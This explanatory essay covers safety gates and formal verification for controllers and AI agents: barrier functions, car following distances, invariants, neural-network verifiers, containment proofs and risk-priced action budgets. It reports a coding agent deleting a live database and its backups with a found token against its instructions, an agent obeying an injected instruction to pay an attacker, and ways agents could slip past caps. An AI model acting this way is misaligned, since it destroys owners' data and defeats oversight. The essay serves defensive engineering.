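> Choose *u* to minimise |*u* − *u*ₐ|², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

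If the agent's command *u*ₐ already satisfies the inequality, the gate leaves it unchanged. For many vehicles, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the problem is simple enough to solve in every control cycle. Hobbs and colleagues credit this approach, among other developments, with making runtime assurance more popular.

For a cart with 1 m/s² brakes on a level floor, a suitable margin is the distance *d* to the wall minus the stopping distance, or *h* = *d* − *v*²/2. If *u* is the cart's acceleration, the inequality becomes *u* ≤ −1 + *αh*/*v*. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s, the agent wants to keep rolling at that speed, and *α* is 1:

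| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Command after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m | no change |
| 3.5 m | 1.5 m | brake at 0.25 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | brake at 0.75 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | brake at 1 m/s² |

As long as *h* is at least zero, the inequality never requires braking at more than 1 m/s², so the brakes can always satisfy it. The distance to the wall alone would not work as *h*, because it shrinks at the cart's current speed whatever the command. Once the cart is approaching too fast, no command can satisfy the inequality immediately.

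A larger *α* delays the correction. With *α* = 5, the gate lets the cart keep rolling until it is 2.4 m from the wall. If the gate then waits half a second before its next decision, the cart will be 1.4 m away and unable to stop. The proof assumes continuous correction, so a gate that acts at intervals needs an extra margin. If there are disturbances, the inequality must also hold for the worst of them. Finding a suitable *h* is usually the hardest part. *ConDR* notes that someone has to supply or learn *h* beforehand. If a Hamilton-Jacobi solution is available, its *V* can serve as *h*.

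### How far to stay behind another car

On a road, the disturbance comes mostly from other people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Mobileye's rules for this case, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted rules that engineers could prove, because showing by test driving that a car makes fewer than one fatal error in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one driving program may miss the next program's odd behaviour and how human drivers react to it.

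The worst case for a following car is that the leader brakes hard while the follower is still speeding up, and the follower then brakes only weakly. The safe distance is:

> *d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒻²/(2*B*ₗ)

The rear and front cars' speeds are *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, *a* is its strongest acceleration during that time, and *b* is its weakest braking afterwards. The front car's strongest braking is *B*ₗ. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms are the same as in the cart's Simplex formula, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

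One car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m during the response time and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8 = 120.1 m to stop, while the leader stops in 30²/16 = 56.3 m. The safe distance is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m.

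If the leader can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m, and the follower could hit it at about 34 km/h. A more cautious designer could assume stronger braking, but with no limit on the leader's braking, the last term disappears and the follower has to stay 135 m back, as if the leader could stop instantly. For cars 5 m long, that would cut lane capacity from about 1,280 cars an hour to about 770. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

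The proof that a follower never hits the leader is by induction. When the distance becomes unsafe, the follower must start braking at *b* or harder by the end of its response time, and keep braking until the distance is safe again or the follower has stopped. The definition of the safe distance guarantees that it can't hit the leader during any such period. The proof assumes that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's maximum, which rules out the mid-braking collision that Koopman and colleagues noticed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check the rule for following in a lane.

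The car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. These limits can't contradict each other because each one only sets a maximum acceleration, whereas the combined shields of Corsi and colleagues could lead to dead ends. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. The program would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation.

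### When everything physically possible counts

A disturbance set that includes every physically possible action can leave a car unable to move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by others on a motorway has no such action, because its neighbours could steer into it. The car could avoid ever being surrounded only by "staying in the parking lot".

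*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) gives the example of a two-lane road. An oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at any moment, so a car that allows for this can never safely pass one. Pedestrians cause the same difficulty. If someone standing a metre from the car's path could cover that metre in half a second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² could be travelling at no more than 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) to stop by then, even if it reacted instantly. On a busy shopping street, it would have to drive at about this speed or slower the whole way. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

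A longer horizon makes the problem worse. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets the horizon to the time the car needs to reach a safe state. From 50 km/h, a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds, and a gentler one at 2 m/s² takes 7. Doubling the time quadruples how far an unknown acceleration can shift another car's position, until that car reaches its top speed. The check therefore rejects more plans when the emergency stop is gentle enough to be comfortable, and the paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

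### Checking each manoeuvre against lawful behaviour

Self-driving cars can avoid freezing by assuming that other road users obey the law. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, start with everything each road user could physically do and remove what traffic rules forbid. Vehicles may brake, accelerate or change lanes suddenly, but they may not reverse, leave the road, enter a lane for oncoming traffic or drive much faster than the speed limit. They must also keep a safe distance behind the autonomous car. Pedestrians may use crossings, walk along the edge of the road and, if they are already heading towards it, cross roughly at right angles. Leaving out a rule doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the car then predicts a larger set of possible movements and drives more cautiously.

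The car's ordinary planner proposes a path several seconds long. A safety layer checks only the first part of this path, which lasted 0.6 seconds in the tests. It also looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts where the first part ends, avoids every position other road users could lawfully occupy, and stops the car where stopping is allowed, which rules out the middle of a junction. If the first part passes and such a manoeuvre exists, the car drives the first part. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe manoeuvre if necessary. The proof uses the same induction as for Black-Box Simplex.

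Pek and colleagues recorded three scenes in real traffic with a BMW 7 series and later ran the safety layer on the recordings. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average. In the first scene, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane, the layer stopped the car before the junction until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. In the second, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road, and a fail-safe manoeuvre slowed the car in time. In the third, a lane change, the layer kept a swerve back to the original lane ready but never used it.

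In the first two scenes, the team also tested a planner that ignored all other road users, to imitate a learning agent that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. The safety layer still prevented every collision, though it had to brake at up to 6 m/s² at the junction. The other road users' movements were recorded beforehand, so these tests don't show how real people would respond to such braking.

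In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff tested a faster version, which takes less than 40 milliseconds per check, on a real BMW. In 127 driving experiments, the car never hit a foam dummy or simulated vehicle. In one experiment, the planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The fail-safe manoeuvre began at the last moment when the car could still stop in time, and the car stopped just short of a dummy vehicle.

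To find out how often the layer would interfere in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips on a 17 km route near Munich. On the trip with the most interventions, the layer failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 were false alarms. Most of those occurred because the program had no right-of-way rules and predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the recorded car's path. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%.

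The same kind of check can supervise a language model. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to make driving decisions, checks them against all the positions that other vehicles could lawfully reach, and keeps a fail-safe plan ready.

### When other people break the rules

If the calculation assumes that other drivers obey the law, the bound guarantees only that the car won't *cause* a collision. A crash with a driver who runs a red light counts as a loss of zero, even though it may kill the passengers. The record of the crash would still matter to the manufacturer because, as Pek and Althoff note, it would prove that someone else had broken the rules.

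The limits assumed in the prediction can also exclude behavior that the law allows. In the BMW tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles never accelerate or brake at more than 5 m/s² and that pedestrians never exceed 2 m/s. A car braking in an emergency can exceed the first limit, and a running child can exceed the second, without necessarily breaking a traffic rule. The tests did allow for drivers who exceed the speed limit by up to 20%.

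If a road user does something outside the predicted set, the program adds that behaviour to its predictions and looks for a new fail-safe manoeuvre, but by then there may not be one. The car can also widen the set in advance for anyone who seems likely to break the rules, as Pek and colleagues did for the pedestrian with the phone. Its safety then depends on guessing correctly who will break them, and the proof doesn't cover that guess. Road users hidden behind a parked lorry are easier to include, because the program can assume that someone is there. Koschi places "phantom" road users wherever the sensors can't see and predicts their movements like anyone else's.

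The planner can also choose manoeuvres that depend less on other people behaving as predicted. When overtaking, a car passes a point of no return, after which it may be unable to drop back safely, and later a point of guaranteed arrival, from which it can certainly finish. Between the two, an oncoming driver who accelerates more than predicted could cause a crash that the car can't avoid. Koschi and co-workers penalise the stretch between these points, so the planner prefers to overtake where that stretch is short. If there is no such stretch, the car always has a safe way out, even if an oncoming driver departs from the prediction partway through.

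## Proving a bound with formal verification

A reachable set usually covers only a few seconds of driving or flight, but formal verification can cover runs of any length. An engineer writes a model of the system and a specification, which states precisely what counts as safe. A computer then constructs or checks a mathematical proof that every run of the model meets the specification, including runs in which the agent makes the worst possible choice at each step. Tests show only that the runs someone tried were safe.

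### Invariants and a refund agent

Many of these proofs rely on an inductive invariant, a condition *I* on the system's state that meets three requirements:

1. *I* holds in every state the system can start in.
2. If *I* holds, it still holds after any step the model allows.
3. Every state in which *I* holds is safe.

The first two requirements ensure that *I* holds at the start, then after one step, then after two, and so on. Together with the third, this means the system is always safe.

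Imagine a shop that lets a language model issue refunds of up to $500 a day in total. A gate keeps a running total *T*, which starts each day at zero. It allows a refund *r* only if

> *T* + *r* ≤ 500

and then adds *r* to *T*. The invariant is *T* ≤ 500. It holds at the start of the day because *T* is zero. An allowed refund raises the total to *T* + *r*, which the gate has just found to be at most 500, and a refused refund leaves the total alone. The third requirement is automatic here because the invariant is also the specification. After refunds of $200 and $250, the gate would allow another $50 but refuse $60. The proof needs no information about the language model, and it covers a million requests as easily as ten.

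Often the specification is true but too weak to serve as its own invariant. Suppose the gate stores only the remaining allowance *R*, allows a refund *r* if *r* ≤ *R*, and then subtracts *r* from *R*. "The shop has paid at most $500" fails the second requirement because it also holds in a state where the shop has paid $500 and *R* is still $100. The gate would then allow a $100 refund, bringing the total to $600. No real run reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out. A stronger invariant does this by requiring that *R* is never negative and that the amount paid plus *R* always equals $500. Finding the right stronger invariant is often the hardest part of a proof.

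The refund proof doesn't cover who receives the money, so an agent that pays the whole $500 to a fraudster still satisfies it. The shop can also lose more than $500 despite the proof. If the software accepts negative refunds, a refund of −$400 takes *T* to −400, and the gate then allows a refund of $900. *T* is now 500, so the theorem still holds, but $900 has left the shop. The proof also assumes that the gate handles one request at a time. If two servers both read a total of $450 and each approve $50, the shop pays $550.

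A designer can close some of these gaps by adding conditions to each call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for retail agents, with policies written in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. In its opening example, an unprotected agent obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output and bills a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unprotected agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and protected agents made none. A working gate should block all such calls, so the more informative result is that the agents' success at their tasks didn't change significantly when the gate gave them feedback on refused calls.

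### Model checking

A model checker takes a model with finitely many states and a specification, often written in the temporal logic that designers also use for shields. Shield synthesis searches such a model for safe actions, while model checking evaluates a finished design. The model checker explores every state the system can reach and either confirms the specification or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. For the rule "payments to customers never exceed $500", it would find the refund of −$400 followed by the refund of $900, and an engineer could see what to fix.

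The number of states limits this method. In whole dollars from $0 to $500, the refund total has 501 possible values. If the shop instead sets a separate $500 cap for each of ten customers, the ten totals have 501¹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible combinations. Model checkers can treat large groups of states as one, and engineers can leave details out of the model, but adding parts to a system still tends to multiply its states.

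Nobody can list the internal states of a large language model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes avoiding this problem by treating the model as an oracle that may return any allowed output at any step. The model checker then examines only the finite system around the language model, such as its memory, its tools and the points where a human must approve an action.

### Theorem proving

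A theorem prover works with symbols instead of listing states, so it can prove the refund rule for every possible cap at once. The user supplies the model, the specification and some or all of the proof, including the invariant. The prover checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If it can't complete the proof, the user often can't tell whether the claim is false or the proof needs a stronger invariant, and no algorithm can decide which for every program.

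The main cost of formal verification used to be expert labour, but language models now do a growing share of the work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) tests a ten-step procedure on more than thirty published algorithms. (Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against conditions the programmer attaches to it.) One result was a machine-checked verification of the Hopcroft-Tarjan triconnectivity test, a notoriously intricate algorithm that checks whether a network would stay connected after losing any two of its nodes. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel.

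A language model's errors in writing a proof do little harm, because the checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. Asking a language model to judge whether a plan is safe offers no such protection. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a model which produces an unsafe plan can also produce a justification for it.

### Neural networks

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a range for each input variable and a condition on the outputs. It returns either a proof that the condition holds for every input within those ranges or an input that violates it, unless it runs out of time first.

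Much of the difficulty comes from neurons that switch on and off. A common type, the ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Take a toy network whose input *x* lies between 0 and 1 and whose output must never exceed 0.6:

> *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

The verifier first bounds the two terms separately, placing the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. These ranges allow *y* to be as high as 1, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the input range at 0.5. Below 0.5, the second neuron is off, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, both neurons are on, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves pass, so the bound is proved. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, so a practical verifier has to avoid most of the splitting.

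Formal verification had an early success with ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers kept the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Researchers trained 45 networks of 300 neurons each as a compact replacement, and *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could prove properties of them. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that the verifier first solves the linear equations from the network's weighted sums and handles the neurons' on-off conditions only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of them. The original proofs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

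Those problems are now easy. Verification programs compete every year, and the latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. In the main track, the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It works much like the toy example, but with tighter estimates and a graphics processor. Its results varied widely between tasks:

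| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

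A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table was among the easiest, partly because some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The smallest image networks were the hardest for the winner. They are transformers, the design behind language models, and contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The organisers of the transformer, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 tasks had also removed questions that a simple method could answer, so success rates on ordinary questions would be higher.

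Verifiers can also have bugs. Programs in the competition lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, yet NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave only one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 questions, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. No competitor found a counterexample to any of them, but the transformer task had few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

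A network can also meet every property on the list and still be unsafe in use, because each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision can result from a long series of turns. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion over many decisions and found the combined system unsafe.

Formal verification is still far from proving such bounds for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It tried to certify that the predicted next token, usually a word or part of one, would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. With a safety multiplier of 1.5 on its error estimates, the method certified 54% of the samples at one size of change, but tests showed that some of the certificates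 were false. Raising the multiplier to 2 eliminated these but lowered the share of samples certified to 40%. Because the multiplier comes from experiments, the result is strong testing, not a proof. Even a proof would establish only that the next token stays the same, which has little bearing on whether it's safe to act on the model's output.

### Checking that the real system still fits the model

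A proof about a vehicle or a water tank applies only while the real system behaves like the model, and the cart's gate could not detect spilled oil. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) converts the verified model into a check that runs on the machine and triggers a fallback when the system's behavior differs from the model.

Their running example is a water tank with level *x*, maximum level *m* and a controller that runs at least once every *ε* seconds. Each time, the controller may choose any net inflow *f*, in litres per second, such that:

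> −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*

If a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and its controller runs every 2 seconds, the tank may take in at most 0.5 litres per second, which adds no more than 1 litre before the next decision. The invariant is 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*, where *x* is the amount in the tank and *m* is its capacity. The upper limit holds because, at flow rate *f* with time *ε* between decisions, the level can rise by at most *fε*, which is no more than *m* − *x*. The controller doesn't have to enforce the lower limit because the model assumes that the level can't fall below zero.

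At each reading, the ModelPlex check tests whether one pass through the model could have led from the previous reading to the current one. For the tank, the check passes if the controller chose a permitted flow, the time *t* since the last reading is at most *ε*, and the new level equals *x* + *ft*. The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives such conditions from the model and proves that the safety theorem covers any real run that meets them.

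If the tank holds 9 litres and fills at 0.5 litres per second, it should contain 9.5 litres after one second. A reading of 9.8 litres is still below the maximum, so a monitor that checked only for overflow would not flag it. The ModelPlex check fails because water is entering faster than the model allows, and the fallback can shut the inlet. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a main difference from a Simplex monitor is that the ModelPlex check covers the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's commands.

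The check can come too late. If a burst pipe adds 5 litres between two readings, the tank overflows before any check fails. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a timely fallback only if there is a known limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. The cart on the oily floor would have had the same problem, because weak braking can't be detected until the cart brakes.

Real sensors also have errors, so a measured level will rarely equal *x* + *ft* exactly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can't fully measure. With *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the model describes the physical surroundings faithfully, which verified monitors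 check while the robot runs.

### Proving the software around an AI agent

A language model can affect the world only through other software. An agentic framework is the program that receives the model's output and carries out the action it specifies, such as reading a file. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the framework and leaves the language model unverified.

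In the Dafny code, the call to the language model is a method with no body. The verifier can't tell what the method does, so it must allow for every possible return value of the declared type, "Action". The result therefore doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, how its developers trained it or what it is trying to do. Verification researchers call this kind of method a havoc oracle. A Simplex monitor treats its untrusted controller in a similar way.

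The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. An abstract model sets out how a safe framework behaves, and an operational model follows the real program more closely. In both, each action produces a "boundary event", such as a file read, and a refused action produces an event with no effect. The theorem requires that:

- every step of the abstract model obeys the safety policy, whatever actions the AI chooses;
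- the two models start in matching states, and every step of the operational model has a matching step in the abstract one, with the same action, a corresponding event and a matching state afterwards;
- whenever a step of the abstract model obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the operational model.

Every step of the operational model therefore obeys the policy. For any run of that model, the proof builds a matching abstract run one step at a time, using the same actions. The abstract run is safe at every step, so the operational run is too.

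Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. Their policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. As with the refund agent's remaining allowance, the proof needed an invariant stronger than the policy itself. The invariant includes, for example, the condition that the length of the recorded history equals the number of steps taken.

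Language models wrote the specifications, models and proofs, which addresses a bottleneck identified in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. The researchers ran this process four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graphs. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny also translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

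The theorem covers a real deployment only if the agent has no way to affect the outside world except through the verified interface. If the agent can also run Python directly or exploit a bug in the operating system, the proof doesn't cover the effects of those actions, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. The operational model also leaves out timing, simultaneous processes and hardware faults.

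The policy can refer only to typed actions, their arguments, modelled events and the system's recorded state. It can limit the size of a payment or restrict where a message is sent, but it can't require that the message be true. The guarantee is also less useful when the interface allows broader actions. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. If one of them were "run any shell command", the proof could show that the agent runs only shell commands, but a shell command can delete every file the agent can access.

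For agents that need a shell, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in isolation, observes its effects and translates them into a small set of modelled actions such as "copy" and "upload". Each file has a label, and a copy inherits the label of the original. An agent may therefore upload a public report, but if it copies a confidential inventory into the report, the identical upload command fails. Because the rules for labels are written in Lean, a designer can prove by induction that a policy holds after any number of actions. The proof is valid only if the translation misses no relevant effect, so the system makes cautious assumptions. For example, if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them.

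### Proofs of the wrong statement

A verifier can reject a faulty proof, but it can't check whether the specification covers what its author intended. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney withheld the framework's code from the step that wrote the safety properties. A language model that sees the code may write properties that simply describe it, and proving them would show only that the code behaves as written.

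Two tests also checked that each specification was strong enough to detect errors. One stripped the invariant down to almost nothing, and the other had a language model insert a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification had to fail in both tests.

The document-retrieval agent passed all of these tests with an empty specification. It was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the researchers' template for safety properties had no entry for documents. The nearest equivalents were a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools. Without access to the code, the language model used these as stand-ins for the document lists, so the proof restricted which documents the agent could read. When the researchers gave it the code for comparison, the model identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was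 then true only because the list of calls was empty, and the proof placed no limit on documents. Dafny accepted both versions of the specification.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. If it can also issue store credit and the gate doesn't add it to *T*, the agent can give away any amount without raising *T*, even though the proof that *T* never exceeds 500 is still correct.

Moon and Varshney also suggest checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. That would catch an empty list, but not a condition that restricts slightly the wrong thing. Their published theorem may contain such a condition, since it requires each file's path to start with the name of the workspace folder. The path "/work/../secrets.txt" starts with "/work", but on many computers it leads to a file outside that folder, because ".." means "go up one level". Unless another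 part of the software resolves such paths first, the agent could read the file without violating the theorem.

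## Pricing and capping a software agent's actions before they run

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups on the same storage volume. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in "staging", a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

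PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data two days later.

AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* records that the agent had used a broadly scoped access token, a kind of password for programs. In a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explained that the agent found this token on disk and sent the deletion to Railway's API, its interface for programs. The API carried out deletions immediately and permanently, whereas a customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window.

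Calculating the worst-case loss would have required knowing that the volume held both the live database and its backups, that a deletion through the API was final, and what the lost bookings were worth. A gate could have stopped the agent based only on the facts that the request would permanently destroy stored data and that nobody had asked for the deletion.

Cursor had already instructed the model not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, but nothing enforced that instruction. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour, but a gate can work without identifying the cause.

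### Between the proposal and the effect

A language model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (such as "issue refund") and gives the details (such as the customer and the amount). The agentic framework reads the message and then runs the tool. A gate can check the call between those two steps, when the details are complete but the tool has not yet run.

As with the proofs about agentic frameworks, this works only if the agent has no other way to act. A gate on a "delete volume" tool would have missed a request that the agent sent directly with a token it had found. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a safer design that keeps all credentials away from the agent, so the model can only propose actions. For each action it approves, the gate issues a signed permit that covers only that action and becomes invalid if the relevant data change before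 the action runs. A single ledger records what all the agents have spent, so two of them can't use the same remaining allowance, as the two refund servers did when they each approved $50. Chen's gate still offers no protection against an agent that obtains a real password.

### Seven classes of action

Chen, who works in a university department of risk management and insurance, treats each action as a small risk to insure. The gate sorts actions into seven classes, and each class has a fixed substitute that the gate can run instead:

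| Class | Example | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | None needed |
| Additive write | Add a row to a table | None needed |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set cap | None needed |
| Modifying write | Change an existing row | Dry run |
| Destructive | Delete a whole table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for human approval |
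| External commitment | Email a customer, file a compliance report | Pass it to a human |

The first three classes of action run without a charge, although reading has a separate budget for privacy reasons. A dry run computes what an update would change and records the result without applying the update. At PocketOS, a dry run would have logged the deletion without carrying it out.

The class depends on what the tool does according to its specification, so neither the model's description nor the tool's name affects it. In one test, a permanent deletion disguised as "archive account" received the same class and charge as an openly labelled one. The contract specifies the substitutes because, if operators could choose them afterwards, they could pick a risky one to make the original action look less risky by comparison.

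When an action fits two classes, such as a bank transfer that also notifies a supplier, Chen's gate treats it as an external commitment, whatever the amount. It does so because a company can estimate how much money a payment might lose, but can't by itself cancel an obligation to someone else. Chen writes that such a reversal "cannot be priced at any budget".

The gate does, however, put a price on external commitments. In Chen's refund tests, they started to run at lower budgets than large refunds did. The ranking determines which substitute applies but doesn't raise the charge. If nobody can price a commitment to a third party, the consistent rule would be to send all such commitments to a human, regardless of the remaining budget.

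### How the gate sets a charge

The charge for an action is the extra risk of running it instead of its substitute, plus a safety margin. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out the mathematics. The risk of an uncertain loss *L* is a kind of average that gives large losses extra weight. For a single step, Chen's reference choice is:

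> *ρ*(*L*) = (1/*γ*) × log E[exp(*γL*)]

E is the ordinary average, and the positive constant *γ* sets how much extra weight large losses receive. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and its substitute is harmless. The average loss is $10, but the risk is about $540 with *γ* = 0.01 and about $954 with *γ* = 0.1. As *γ* grows, the risk approaches the worst case of $1,000.

Someone has to supply the formula with the possible losses and their probabilities, from a simulator, a causal model or past records. If a proposal is garbled, the gate evaluates up to five plausible readings and uses the highest risk estimate.

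### A budget that only shrinks

The gate runs an action only if its charge fits in the remaining budget, and then subtracts the charge. Suppose an agent starts with a budget of 500:

1. It proposes an update with a charge of 120. The gate runs it, leaving 380.
2. It proposes a refund with a charge of 300. The gate runs it, leaving 80.
3. It proposes to delete a table, with a charge of 400. The gate logs the proposal and doesn't run it.

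Which actions run depends on the order in which the agent proposes them. If it had proposed the deletion first, the gate would have run it, leaving 100 in the budget, and then stopped both the update and the refund. A budget of 500 therefore doesn't protect the table. An operator who wants no deletions needs either a rule against them or a budget smaller than the charge for one.

The gate doesn't return the charge if an action turns out to be harmless, so the budget can run out even if nothing has gone wrong.

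Chen's budget theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every charge is at least as large as the true extra risk of its action. Under this assumption, the true extra risks of all the actions the gate runs add up to no more than the starting budget, with the same probability. This follows because the gate keeps the total of the charges within the budget, and the true risks are no larger than the charges.

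The theorem limits risk rather than actual loss, so an action with a charge of $540 can still lose $1,000. *Insuring Every Action* has a second version that covers losses directly, measured relative to the substitute. It requires each charge to cover the actual loss with high probability, and it divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps. For 20 actions and a total chance of 5%, each charge has to be high enough 99.75% of the time. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence for one kind of action, an operator would need about 1,200 past cases with no undercharges. The second version does not limit how large the loss might be in the remaining 5%.

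It is hard to ensure that the charges are high enough to cover the losses. Chen sets the safety margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases it on the size of past errors. The basic method works if new cases resemble old ones, but they may not if the agent changes its behaviour in response to the charges. Chen points this out and leaves a solution to later work. Chen had also not yet tested the charges on held-out data. The budget therefore strictly limits the total charged, but it limits actual losses only if the charges are high enough.

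### Ten coupons instead of one refund

Individually small actions can add up to a large loss, as Knight Capital's trades did. In an early version of Chen's gate, a $500 refund had a charge of 675, which exceeded a budget of 500. But coupons of up to $50 had no charge, so an agent could give away the same $500 by issuing ten of them.

Chen's remedy is to base the charge on a running total. If *E* is the amount paid out so far, the total charge is:

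> *Φ*(*E*) = 1.5 × max(*E* − 50, 0)

Each new payment costs *Φ* after the payment minus *Φ* before it. The first $50 coupon is still free, but each of the next nine costs 75, for a total of 675, the same as the single refund. For any *Φ*, the total is the same however the payment is split, because the intermediate values cancel when the differences are added, leaving only *Φ* at the end minus *Φ* at the start.

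With a budget of 500, this rule would still let the first seven coupons through, for a charge of 450. Chen therefore adds a second rule, which calculates the charge for the whole bundle before any part of it runs. The bundle's charge is 675, which is over the budget, so none of the coupons goes out. This works only if the gate can identify the ten coupons as one bundle before it issues the first.

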